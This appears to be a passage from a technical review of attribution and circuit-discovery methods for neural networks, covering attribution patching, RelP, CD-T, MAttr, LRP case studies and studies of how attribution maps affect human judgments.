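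Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the estimate to edges, the direct connections through which one component's output enters a later component. They compared the estimates with the effects of actually patching each edge in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The two were only weakly related, with an R² of 0.27 (a correlation of 0.52).

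The fitted line had a slope of 0.531, and Syed and colleagues concluded that attribution patching makes edges look about twice as important as they are. The slope alone is weak evidence for this, because two sets of scores with equal spread and a correlation of 0.52 would give a slope of 0.52 even if neither set were larger on average. They found better evidence in a few outlying edges. When they gradually moved the activations for these edges from one value to the other, the output levelled off along the way, as in the alarm example, so the initial gradient overestimated the total effect.

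Despite these errors, keeping the edges with the largest estimates worked better than ACDC on two of three tasks for recovering circuits that people had found by hand. ACDC, a slower search published by Arthur Conmy and colleagues in 2023, patches edges one after another and removes those with little effect. A method can find a circuit even with poor estimates of the edges' effects, as long as it ranks the important edges near the top. On the documentation task, Syed and colleagues got better results by using attribution patching to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

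Attribution patching also requires a target output with a nonzero gradient. ACDC often uses the KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's predictions are from the original ones. Before any patching, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so every gradient is zero and attribution patching scores every edge as unimportant.

### RelP

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with a coefficient from LRP. LRP's relevance for an activation $a$ can be written as $a\rho$, where $\rho$ plays the part of a slope. RelP (relevance patching) uses this coefficient in the same formula:

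$$\hat c_n = \big(a_n(x') - a_n(x)\big)^\top \rho_n(x)$$

RelP takes the same two forward passes and one backward pass. Its coefficients come from the transformer rules that treat the normalization scale as a constant and pass relevance through activation functions unchanged. In the models with gated feed-forward layers, it also uses the half rule.

The earlier normalization example shows why this can help. The vector (3, 4) has length 5, and the target is twice its first normalized entry plus the second, which equals 2. If we patch the vector to (4, 3), the target rises to 2.2. The gradients of 0.16 and −0.12 predict a rise of 0.28. If we hold the scale constant, the coefficients are 0.4 and 0.2, which predict the correct rise of 0.2.

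Holding the scale constant gives the exact answer here because the patch doesn't change the vector's length. If we patch the vector to (6, 8) instead, the true effect is zero. The gradient also gives zero, but holding the scale constant predicts a rise of 2. Swapping two names in an otherwise identical sentence probably changes the length of most activations only slightly, which suits RelP.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP with 100 pairs of sentences about one person giving something to another. They built the sentences from three similar templates and used the difference between the two names' logits as the target. The table shows the correlation between each method's estimates and the effects of real patching in eight models. Each cell lists attribution patching first and RelP second.

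| Model | Feed-forward (MLP) outputs | Residual stream | Attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.20 → 0.99 | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.55 → 0.99 | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.96 → 0.98 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.01 → 0.96 | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.51 → 0.97 | 0.73 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.99 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.50 → 0.95 | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 0.72 → 0.98 | 0.68 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.97 |
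| Qwen2 7B | 0.47 → 0.62 | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.91 → 0.95 | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 |

The largest gain was for feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 Large, where the correlation rose from 0.006 to 0.956. A few very bad estimates can make a correlation of this kind very low, so 0.006 doesn't mean that every estimate was useless. Nanda had already found that the first feed-forward block of GPT-2 Small, which acts almost as a second embedding, causes particular problems for such estimates.

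The gain for attention outputs was small in most models because attribution patching was already accurate, and the correlation fell slightly in GPT-2 Small. RelP was much less accurate on Qwen2 7B, the largest model tested, than on the others. A correlation doesn't show whether the estimates have the right size, and the tests used only one kind of sentence.

The results support LRP's treatment of normalization and activation functions. They don't test its rules for attention, because Rezaei Jafari and colleagues didn't use those rules and instead let ordinary gradients pass through the attention weights. The results also don't validate ordinary relevance maps, because those maps multiply the coefficient by the whole activation, while RelP multiplies it by the difference in activation between two runs.

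In a second experiment, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with IG on subject–verb agreement in Pythia 70M. The components were features from sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. The researchers used each method to choose a circuit of features from 300 sentences, then measured the circuit's faithfulness on 100 new ones. Faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that remains when everything outside the circuit is set to its average activation.

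RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from IG, which used ten steps and took much more computation. RelP did somewhat better when the components were single neurons. With either method, about 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. These figures leave out the first third of each circuit because the early layers mostly process particular words that may not occur in the new sentences.

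### Searching for circuits with CD-T

CD-T, the version of contextual decomposition for transformers, finds circuits without gradients or patching. Hsu and colleagues start from the model's output and compute how much each attention head contributes to it. They keep the highest-scoring heads, then look for earlier heads that contribute to those, and so on back through the layers. After each round, they drop any head whose removal improves the circuit's performance.

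They tested the search on three tasks for which researchers had already found circuits by hand. The first two were the choice between two names and the Python documentation task. In the third, GPT-2 Small had to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.

The main measure was the ROC AUC, the probability that a head from the hand-made circuit ranks above a head from outside it. CD-T averaged 97 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It took seconds, whereas ACDC often took hours and was no more accurate on any of the tasks. Attribution patching was about as fast as CD-T and slightly less accurate on two tasks. CD-T was especially good at finding backup heads, which can take over when others are disabled, and heads that lower the correct name's logit. When CD-T scores one internal component's contribution to another, it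 ignores the sign, so heads that work against the answer can rank as high as those that support it.

Hsu and colleagues also found that the CD-T circuits for the name and year tasks were more faithful than at least 80 per cent of random circuits, even when the random ones contained up to about 60 per cent of the model's heads. The paper's summary describes CD-T's circuits as "80% more faithful", but the test didn't measure how much more faithful they were. On all three tasks, CD-T needed fewer heads than attribution patching to match the full model's performance. The hand-made circuits did better than those of the same size from either method.

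These circuits contain only attention heads. CD-T can also decompose feed-forward blocks, but Hsu and colleagues left them all in place. Parts of the search, such as the number of heads to keep in each round, also need manual tuning.

### Hand-made circuits as a standard

The documentation task shows how a hand-made circuit can mislead. The model has 32 heads. The comparison used only examples that the full model answers correctly. The logit difference is the logit of the correct variable name minus the highest logit of any other name in the function.

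| Heads kept | Number of heads | Correct answers | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 32 | 100% | 3.66 |
| Circuit found by hand | 8 | 54% | 2.88 |
| Circuit found by hand, plus three heads | 11 | 66% | 3.52 |
| CD-T circuit | 9 | 57% | 3.24 |

The researchers who found the original circuit by hand had noticed that adding three more heads improved it, but the ROC AUC test used the version without them. CD-T found all three, and each counted as a mistake. Of the other heads in CD-T's circuit, five are in the hand-made circuit and only one is in neither version.

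Researchers also found these circuits largely by patching, so agreement with the circuits partly measures agreement with patching and with the researchers' decisions about when to stop looking. Syed and colleagues add that the standard exists only for tasks people already understand, where an automatic search is least useful.

### How consistent and specific circuits are

A circuit that explains how a model performs a task should contain mostly the same components from one example to the next and differ from the circuits for unrelated tasks. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested both properties on five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks that included addition, logic, choosing between two names, and science questions.

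Li and Subramani found circuits with RelP and with EAP-IG, a form of attribution patching that averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. For each example, they selected the top-scoring 10 per cent of components. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected in at least half of its examples. In the table, reuse is the median share of an example's components that belong to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they set a circuit's activations to zero and recorded the fall in accuracy. The specificity gap is the fall caused by removing a task's own circuit minus the average fall caused by removing another task's circuit.

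| Components and method | Reuse | Specificity gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and feed-forward blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and feed-forward blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Single neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Single neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and blocks were consistent, but removing the circuit for addition hurt performance on another task about as much as removing that task's own circuit. Neuron circuits were specific but shared few neurons across examples. Autoencoder features behaved much like neurons in the one model where Li and Subramani tested them. In Llama 3.2 3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components. Of these, 14 were feed-forward blocks, which probably do work that almost any task needs.

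The choice of method also changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. For the same task, the components that both methods selected made up only 23 per cent of those that either selected, compared with about 5 per cent expected by chance for two random tenths of a model. The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, by 56 per cent on average.

Removing an EAP-IG circuit of heads and blocks also lowered accuracy far more than removing a RelP one. The drop exceeded that from removing a random set of the same size by 56 per cent of the original accuracy for EAP-IG and 11 per cent for RelP. This is compatible with RelP's close agreement with patching, because patching changes one component at a time to a value from a similar text, whereas this test sets a whole group to zero. EAP-IG also tends to choose feed-forward blocks. In the two Gemma models, these blocks made up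 more than 90 per cent of its circuits, so too few remained outside the circuit to form a random set with the same mixture of components.

Li and Subramani's version of RelP also differed from the original by treating attention weights as constants and computing the coefficients on the contrasting input instead of the original input. Their results therefore can't show which change to the gradient caused the disagreement with EAP-IG.

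### SHAP and IG scores for learned features

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, asked whether attribution scores for autoencoder features match the features' measured effects. They trained a small classifier to recognize positive film reviews from features in the seventh layer of GPT-2 Small and scored each feature's contribution to the classifier. They then raised each of 116 features inside GPT-2 itself and measured how much the difference between the logits of "wonderful" and "awful" changed.

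The sizes of the SHAP and IG scores correlated with the sizes of the measured effects at about 0.28 when the classifier was a neural network and 0.26 when it was linear. The signs of the scores did not predict whether a feature made GPT-2 more positive or more negative. Yet SHAP, IG and gradient×input correlated much more strongly with one another, at 0.42 to 0.80. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between attribution methods is not evidence that their scores match causal effects.

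That conclusion is reasonable, but the SHAP and IG scores explain the classifier, while the interventions change GPT-2. The low correlations therefore don't show that either method failed. Both methods are exact for the linear classifier, so errors in calculating the contributions can't explain the mismatch with the measured effects.

Chance differences between two sets of reviews are another likely cause of the results for signs. Each feature's overall score is an average over 2,000 reviews. In the linear case, this equals the feature's weight times the difference between its average in those reviews and its average in 100 background reviews. Both sets come from the same dataset, so the averages should differ only by chance. A feature with a weight of 2 and averages of 0.49 and 0.50 scores −0.02, although raising the feature's value makes the classifier more positive. The classifier's weights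 don't depend on this difference, and their correlation with the signed effects was 0.41.

Scores for single reviews also avoid the averaging. For the linear classifier, their correlation with the signed effects among features active in a review was still weak, at 0.14, compared with −0.31 for the averaged scores.

The researchers also edited sentences so they knew where the sentiment had changed. When they added a positive or negative clause, the SHAP scores ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one about 79 per cent of the time. When they deleted the only emotional word, this fell to 52 per cent, close to chance. The researchers suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly, so none stands out.

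### Learning the scores

Patching one component at a time misses redundancy. If two heads both supply the right name, patching only one may leave the answer unchanged. Testing every combination of $n$ components would take $2^n$ runs.

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) instead learns the scores by gradient descent. The method, MAttr, starts every component at a score of zero. At each training step it picks a random number $k$, keeps roughly the $k$ highest-scoring components at their original values, and moves the others toward their values on a contrasting input. It then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. Because $k$ varies, training produces a single ranking that covers circuits of every size.

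Gradient×input and IG are early stages of this process. The gradient at the first step is a form of gradient×input, and the expected scores after one step are a weighted form of IG. Further training lets the scores reflect how components work together.

Arora and colleagues report a score of 5.6 on a public benchmark for finding circuits, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The score averages faithfulness over circuits of many sizes, and circuits that exactly reproduced the model's behaviour at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means many of the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model does, presumably because they leave out components that work against that answer.

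Arora and colleagues acknowledge that this measure has no upper limit and propose another, based on how often a circuit gives the original answer, with more weight on small circuits. On that measure, MAttr was better than IG or slightly worse, depending on the kind of component. Training MAttr more often on small circuits could make it beat IG, but this lowered its score on the first measure.

MAttr ranks components over a whole dataset, so it doesn't explain individual predictions, and on some tasks it takes thousands of training steps. But its ranking is a useful comparison for judging other methods. On heads and feed-forward blocks, it was close to the rankings from patching and AttnLRP. Rankings from the weaker gradient methods differed from it mainly on feed-forward blocks, where attribution patching also did worst in the RelP experiments.

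### How the contrasting input affects the result

Activation patching measures a real effect, but that effect depends on the pair of inputs compared, just as CD-T's results depend on the choice of mean. If the contrasting text only swaps the names, patching misses any head that responds to all sentences about giving, even if the model needs that head for the task.

The same issue affects some of Li and Subramani's tasks. They create a contrasting input for a science question by reordering the answer choices so that the correct letter changes. The question and the correct answer stay the same, so a component that retrieves the relevant fact may have a similar activation in both runs and score low. The resulting circuit may describe how the model picks a letter more than how it answers science questions.

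The result also depends on the direction of the patch. In the alarm example, silencing one of two triggered detectors has no effect, so that detector is not necessary, but triggering one of two silent detectors sets off the alarm, so that detector is sufficient.

Some results depend less on the replacement value. When Li and Subramani repeated their tests with average activations instead of zeros, the drops in accuracy correlated at 0.97 with the original ones. Hsu and colleagues found a larger difference on two of their three tasks, where circuits based on average activations were more faithful than those based on zeros.

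Patching is the right reference for attribution patching and RelP, because both are designed to predict its result for a given pair of inputs. It is a weaker reference for methods that measure something else. LRP scores, for example, need no contrasting input, so a disagreement with patching may mean that the LRP score is wrong or that the two methods compare the activation with different things. Repeating the patches with several kinds of contrasting input would help show which is the case, but the RelP experiments used only one kind.

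## Case studies on real tasks and experiments with people

People mostly use attribution to learn something new about a network or to make it work better. Nearly all published cases are successes that researchers chose to report, so it matters how they checked the conclusions they drew from the scores. Controlled experiments with people are rarer, and their results are less encouraging.

### A copyright tag on photographs of horses

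The best-known discovery made with LRP concerns a classifier for PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The classifier recognized horses well in test images, but in work published in 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues found that many of its LRP maps put most of the relevance on a line of text in a corner. The text was a copyright tag from a photography archive, and it appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures.

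They then removed the tag from the images, and the classifier no longer recognized the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a sports car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. These checks don't depend on LRP being right. Test accuracy could not have exposed the shortcut, because the test photographs came from the same source as the training photographs and had the same tag.

The classifier used Fisher vectors, an older technique based on statistics of small image patches, rather than a neural network. For a neural network trained on the same task, most of the relevance fell on horses and riders. The shortcut was also easy to spot, since the tag was visible text that anyone could identify once it was highlighted. To avoid inspecting thousands of maps by hand, Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped similar maps automatically, and the tagged photographs formed their own groups.

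### Attention heads in a translation system

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, used LRP to find which attention heads matter in translation from English into Russian, German and French. The encoder, the part of the network that reads the English sentence, had six layers with eight heads each. For each word the system produced, the researchers propagated the highest logit back to these heads and calculated each head's share of its layer's relevance, then averaged the shares over a set of sentences.

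In every layer, a few heads had much more relevance than the rest. Most of these had a recognizable function. Some nearly always attended to the word just before or after, and others followed grammatical relations. In a model trained on film subtitles, one head linked verbs to their subjects 77 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for always choosing the most common distance between the two. The most relevant head in the first layer picked out rare words. In the subtitle model, it attended to the rarest word in 66 per cent of the sentences that contained an uncommon one.

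Voita and colleagues then pruned the encoder. They multiplied each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 and trained the encoder further with a penalty for open gates, so that the gates of dispensable heads closed. On news and other formal text, removing 38 of the 48 heads lowered BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one, by 0.15 points. On subtitles, a model with only four heads scored within 0.25 points of the full model. The heads with recognizable functions were pruned last, and a subtitle model with 17 heads still had all three kinds.

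Voita and colleagues take the pruning result as confirmation of the LRP results, but the evidence is indirect. The pruning never used the LRP scores, and the extra training let heads change. Some positional heads started to track grammatical relations after other heads were removed. Pruning therefore shows that the functions matter, but not that LRP ranked the original heads correctly. A more direct test would remove heads in the order of their LRP scores, without further training, and compare the drop in performance with that from removing heads in a random order.

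It would also be useful to compare LRP with a simple measure of how concentrated each head's attention is. Heads that concentrated on one word tended to have high relevance, so this measure might have found most of the same heads. The rare-word head is the exception, because its attention was spread out but LRP still ranked it first in its layer. LRP's success is also a little surprising, since Voita and colleagues divided relevance among the factors of each product by the proportional rule, which did very badly in the arithmetic tests on LSTMs.

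### Reassigning delayed rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. If the reward comes long after the action that earned it, the agent needs many attempts to connect the two. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) turned this into an attribution problem. They trained an LSTM to predict the total reward of an episode, such as one game, and rewarded each action according to its contribution to the prediction.

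They considered integrated gradients and LRP but preferred something simpler. The LSTM predicts the final total at every step, and the new reward is the change in that prediction:

$$r_t = g_t - g_{t-1}$$

Suppose a game gives 10 points at the end, and the predicted scores after each of four moves are 2, 2, 9 and 10. If the prediction starts at 0, the moves receive rewards of 2, 0, 7 and 1. The third move gets most of the reward immediately. With LRP or integrated gradients, its reward would also depend on what happened later, which adds noise.

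These differences telescope, as do those in Murdoch and Szlam's first score for words in an LSTM. Later forget gates are less of a problem here because RUDDER's LSTM learns to predict the total at each step, so a change in the prediction is meaningful on its own.

The LSTM could still assign credit to the wrong step. If the screen shows the points collected so far, the network can read the total from the last screen and ignore the moves that earned it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues therefore give the LSTM the difference between successive states. They also add a correction at the end of each episode so that the new rewards always sum to the original total. They prove that the best strategy then stays the same however the rewards are divided, a safeguard that few other uses of attribution have. Bad attribution can still slow learning down.

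One task used to test RUDDER takes 20 moves, but only the first two matter. The right pair loses 50 points immediately and earns 150 at the end, while any other pair earns 50 immediately. Over 100 trials, RUDDER learned the task significantly faster than all the methods it was compared with, and its advantage grew with the length of the delay.

The results on 52 Atari games are less clear. Adding RUDDER to a standard learning algorithm led to faster learning on 32 games and slower learning on 20, and to higher final scores on 29 and lower ones on 23. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 32 to 20 would occur about one time in eight, and one at least as uneven as 29 to 23 about half the time. Arjona-Medina and colleagues report considerable gains on four games that they selected for their delayed rewards. In Bowling, for example, RUDDER gave the new rewards to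 the actions that steered the ball. They warn that the method may not help when rewards come quickly, because training the LSTM takes extra time.

### Causal links between time series

A network that forecasts many time series at once has to learn which series help predict which others. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* uses this to look for causes. It trains a transformer to predict the next values and, for each series, takes the $k$ past values with the highest average absolute LRP scores as its causes.

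They justify the method with a theorem. Under certain assumptions, series $j$ at a lag of $\ell$ steps directly causes series $i$ exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(X_{i,t} \mid \text{past})}{\partial x_{j,t-\ell}}\right)^2\right] > 0$$

In other words, changing that one past value while holding the rest of the past fixed must change the distribution of the next value. The assumptions are that causes never act within the same time step, that the network's input reaches far enough back, that no hidden variable creates a false link, and that effects do not cancel exactly. The theorem is about derivatives of the true distribution, so using LRP scores from a trained network adds an approximation.

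The assumption about hidden variables often fails in practice. Suppose a cold spell raises heating demand today and bursts pipes tomorrow, and the data include demand and repairs but not the temperature. High demand then predicts repairs, so a good forecasting network will use it and a faithful attribution method will give it a high score, even though lowering demand would not prevent any pipes from bursting.

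On simulated series without hidden variables, the transformer method usually matched or beat established causal discovery methods, especially for nonlinear effects, long delays and relationships that change over time. Simpler methods needed less data when the relationships were linear. As the researchers added hidden variables, the transformer method found more false links and became less accurate. They got much better results by passing the links it found to a second method that allows for hidden variables. The user also has to choose $k$, which means guessing how many causes each series has.

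The experiments tested attention weights as an alternative to LRP. In a one-layer transformer, the attention weights recovered the links fairly well and mostly agreed with LRP, but in deeper transformers they indicated little about the links.

### Why small language models fail benchmarks

Tan and colleagues used AttnLRP to explain the difference between language models' logits for a wrong token and a better one. The table shows how many failures they collected on each of four benchmarks and how many of those had a clear pair of tokens to compare.

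| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Share with a clear pair | Average input (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | 54 |
| GAIA2 | Long tasks with tools | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% | 116 |
| EvalPlus | Programming | 270 | 19.6% | 169 |

One prompt asked for a Japanese travel itinerary in Shakespearean style, without any commas. The smallest model began "In the land of thy golden halls" and then added a comma. In a larger model's map, the word "commas" in the prompt had a negative score, meaning that it counted against the mistake, but in the smallest model's map it did not. Tan and colleagues call this underweighting a relevant token, and it was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks.

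They analysed 57 failures in detail from the three benchmarks other than GAIA2, although the published percentages imply about 145 clear cases on those benchmarks. The map of the input was enough to explain 34 of the 57. If that share holds for all the clear cases, such a map would explain roughly one in seven of all failures on these benchmarks. For the other 23, they traced relevance from layer to layer, which explained some of them. Many mathematical errors remained unexplained. In one, a model calculating 1.0175 to the power of 20 had written "1.4" and then chose 0 as the next digit instead of 1, and a score for each token cannot show how it calculated the power.

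Judging whether a map explains a failure is also subjective. Two annotators working independently agreed in 71 per cent of the instruction-following cases but only about half of the mathematics and programming cases. After they discussed their definitions, agreement on the programming cases rose from 47 to 88 per cent.

Tan and colleagues compared three methods on 60 failures. They masked the highest-scoring tokens one by one until the model no longer preferred the wrong token.

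| Method | Tokens masked, on average | Failures where the prediction changed |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

Tan and colleagues call it a fix when masking tokens changes the model's first choice to any other token. Masking the word "halls" might get rid of the comma by making the sentence ungrammatical. They did not compare against a random ranking, so we don't know how many tokens it would take to change the prediction by chance. The gap between the two LRP methods is small, and Tan and colleagues say either would serve. The plain gradient did clearly worse. In the itinerary example, it highlighted "Japan" and "Shakespearean", whereas both versions of LRP gave more weight to "not allowed" and "commas".

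Larger models often avoided the mistakes, and their scores for the same pairs of tokens were more negative in every part of the text. Tan and colleagues see this as evidence that the larger models had genuinely improved. But the scores divide up the logit difference, which becomes negative when a model corrects a mistake, so some of this change was bound to happen. The scores for the instructions are more informative, because the instructions had not counted against the mistakes in the smallest model but clearly did in the larger ones.

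### Relevance as a control signal

Language models that accept images sometimes describe objects that aren't there, perhaps because they rely too much on the text. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* tries to correct this using AttnLRP scores. Each time the model produces a token, the method slightly adjusts the keys and values in the attention layers so that image tokens get more of the relevance. A penalty keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones, and the method discards the adjustments after each token. The researchers call it LIME, but it is unrelated to the older attribution method of that name.

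They tested it on LLaVA-1.5, a model with 7 billion parameters. On questions about whether an object appears in a picture, accuracy rose from 79.8 to 87.9 per cent. The best of five competing methods reached 87.0. When the model wrote captions, the share of sentences that mentioned a nonexistent object fell from 52 to 42.7 per cent. The share of objects present that the captions mentioned also fell, from 75.2 to 72 per cent, so part of the improvement may come from saying less. The method also helped two audio models answer questions about whether a sound occurs in a recording.

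The method raised the image tokens' share of the relevance from 10 to 17 per cent. It was designed to do this, so the increase is not independent evidence of better use of the image. A better check is where the extra relevance went. In 100 pictures that contained the object in question, the share of the image's relevance inside the object's bounding box rose from 27 to 35 per cent, although the method was not given the object's location. A version given the location reached 37 per cent.

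The lower hallucination rates show that the AttnLRP scores carry enough information to improve the output. They do not show that the scores were correct, because other changes to the keys and values might also have helped. The method requires extra computation because it differentiates through the relevance calculation several times for every token.

### Attribution across reasoning steps

A model that writes out its reasoning bases its answer partly on that text. If we score only the prompt's direct effect on the answer, we miss its indirect effects through the earlier reasoning steps. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, combine the direct effects to recover the indirect ones.

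One approach applies an existing attribution method to each sentence the model generates, sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. Suppose 20 per cent of an answer's score is assigned to the first sentence of the prompt and 80 per cent to a reasoning step. Of the reasoning step's own score, 25 per cent comes from the first sentence and 75 per cent from the second. The first sentence's total is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4, and the second's is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Direct scores alone would give the second sentence zero, even though it contributed more than the first.

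If $A$ is the table of direct shares, the total influence is

$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I-A)^{-1}$$

where each power of $A$ adds paths with one more step. This is much like attention rollout, with generated sentences in place of layers, and it has the same inability to show negative evidence. If the model considers an objection and rejects it, the objection gets either a positive score or none.

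Walker and Ewetz tested their method with five attribution methods on multi-step tasks, using Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They report average improvements of up to 40 per cent over direct scores, and a maximum improvement of 134 per cent. They say the graph is a simplified account of how influence spreads through the text and does not describe the model's internal computation.

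### Predicting and correcting a classifier

Several researchers who proposed attribution methods also tested them on people. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 43 online workers maps of pictures that contained two kinds of object and asked which object each map was for. The workers were right 44 per cent of the time with guided backpropagation and 61 per cent with Guided Grad-CAM. Singh and colleagues gave ACD's hierarchies to 11 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning, and reported that the hierarchies helped them tell which of two networks was more accurate. This task is closer to a practical use than that of Selvaraju and colleagues, which measured how readable the maps were, but 11 students are too few to establish much.

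A harder test is whether attribution maps help people anticipate a classifier's mistakes. In 2020, Hua Shen and Ting-Hao Huang showed 150 online workers pictures that a classifier had labelled wrongly, told them the correct label, and asked them to guess which label the classifier had given. Workers who also saw attribution maps were about 10 per cent less accurate.

In a 2021 study, Giang Nguyen and colleagues asked 320 lay people and 11 experts to catch an image classifier's errors. Participants saw a photograph and the classifier's label and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw an attribution map, and others saw the most similar pictures from the training set. On everyday objects, the maps were no more useful than the similar pictures. On dog breeds, people who used maps made worse decisions than the classifier alone. Automatic measures of map quality correlated poorly with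 how well people did, so a method that scores best on a benchmark may be no more useful to people than other methods.

Maps may also make people too trusting. In 2022, Sunnie Kim and colleagues ran experiments with nearly 1,000 participants, using Grad-CAM and three classifiers designed to be interpretable. The explanations made people more inclined to believe a prediction whether it was right or wrong.

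Julien Colin and colleagues got more mixed results in a 2022 study with 1,150 online participants. People studied examples of a classifier's decisions, with or without attribution maps, and then predicted its decisions on new images. Maps helped when the classifier used the background to tell huskies from wolves, and when it sorted leaves that untrained people can't tell apart. They didn't help with ImageNet photographs of similar animals, such as two kinds of fox. One likely reason is that a map shows where the evidence is, but not what it is. The location is enough when the classifier relies on the snow instead of the dog. But if it relies on the head for both kinds of fox, a map can't show which detail of the head separates them.

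### Unknown shortcuts and chest X-rays

Published cases like the copyright tag are ones in which someone found a shortcut, so they don't show how reliably maps expose them. Julius Adebayo, Michael Muelly and colleagues tested this in 2022 by training networks to rely on artifacts they had added to medical images and photographs of dogs. The artifacts included a visible tag and a blurred background. Attribution maps and two other kinds of explanation were ineffective at revealing an artifact if the user did not already know what to look for. The blur was especially hard to detect, presumably because it has no distinct location for a map to highlight. Some maps also seemed to show a network relying on an artifact that it did not use. People looking for shortcuts could therefore find false ones, which is why it was important that Lapuschkin and colleagues edited their images.

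In a 2022 study, Adriel Saporta and colleagues compared seven methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and LRP, with radiologists at locating signs of disease on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM generally came closest to the radiologists, but all seven methods did significantly worse than they did, especially on small or irregularly shaped findings. A map that misses the disease may still be faithful to the network, but it is a poor guide to where the disease is.

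The clearest evidence on how heatmaps affect medical decisions comes from a randomized experiment that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in 2023. They gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked them to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some cases came with predictions from an ordinary AI model and others with predictions from a deliberately biased one, which might, for example, diagnose pneumonia because a patient was over 80. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps. Without AI predictions, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time.

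| Predictions | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps for the biased model highlighted features irrelevant to the diagnosis, so they could have served as a warning. They reduced the harm from the biased predictions by about 2 points, which was not statistically significant, and most of the harm remained.
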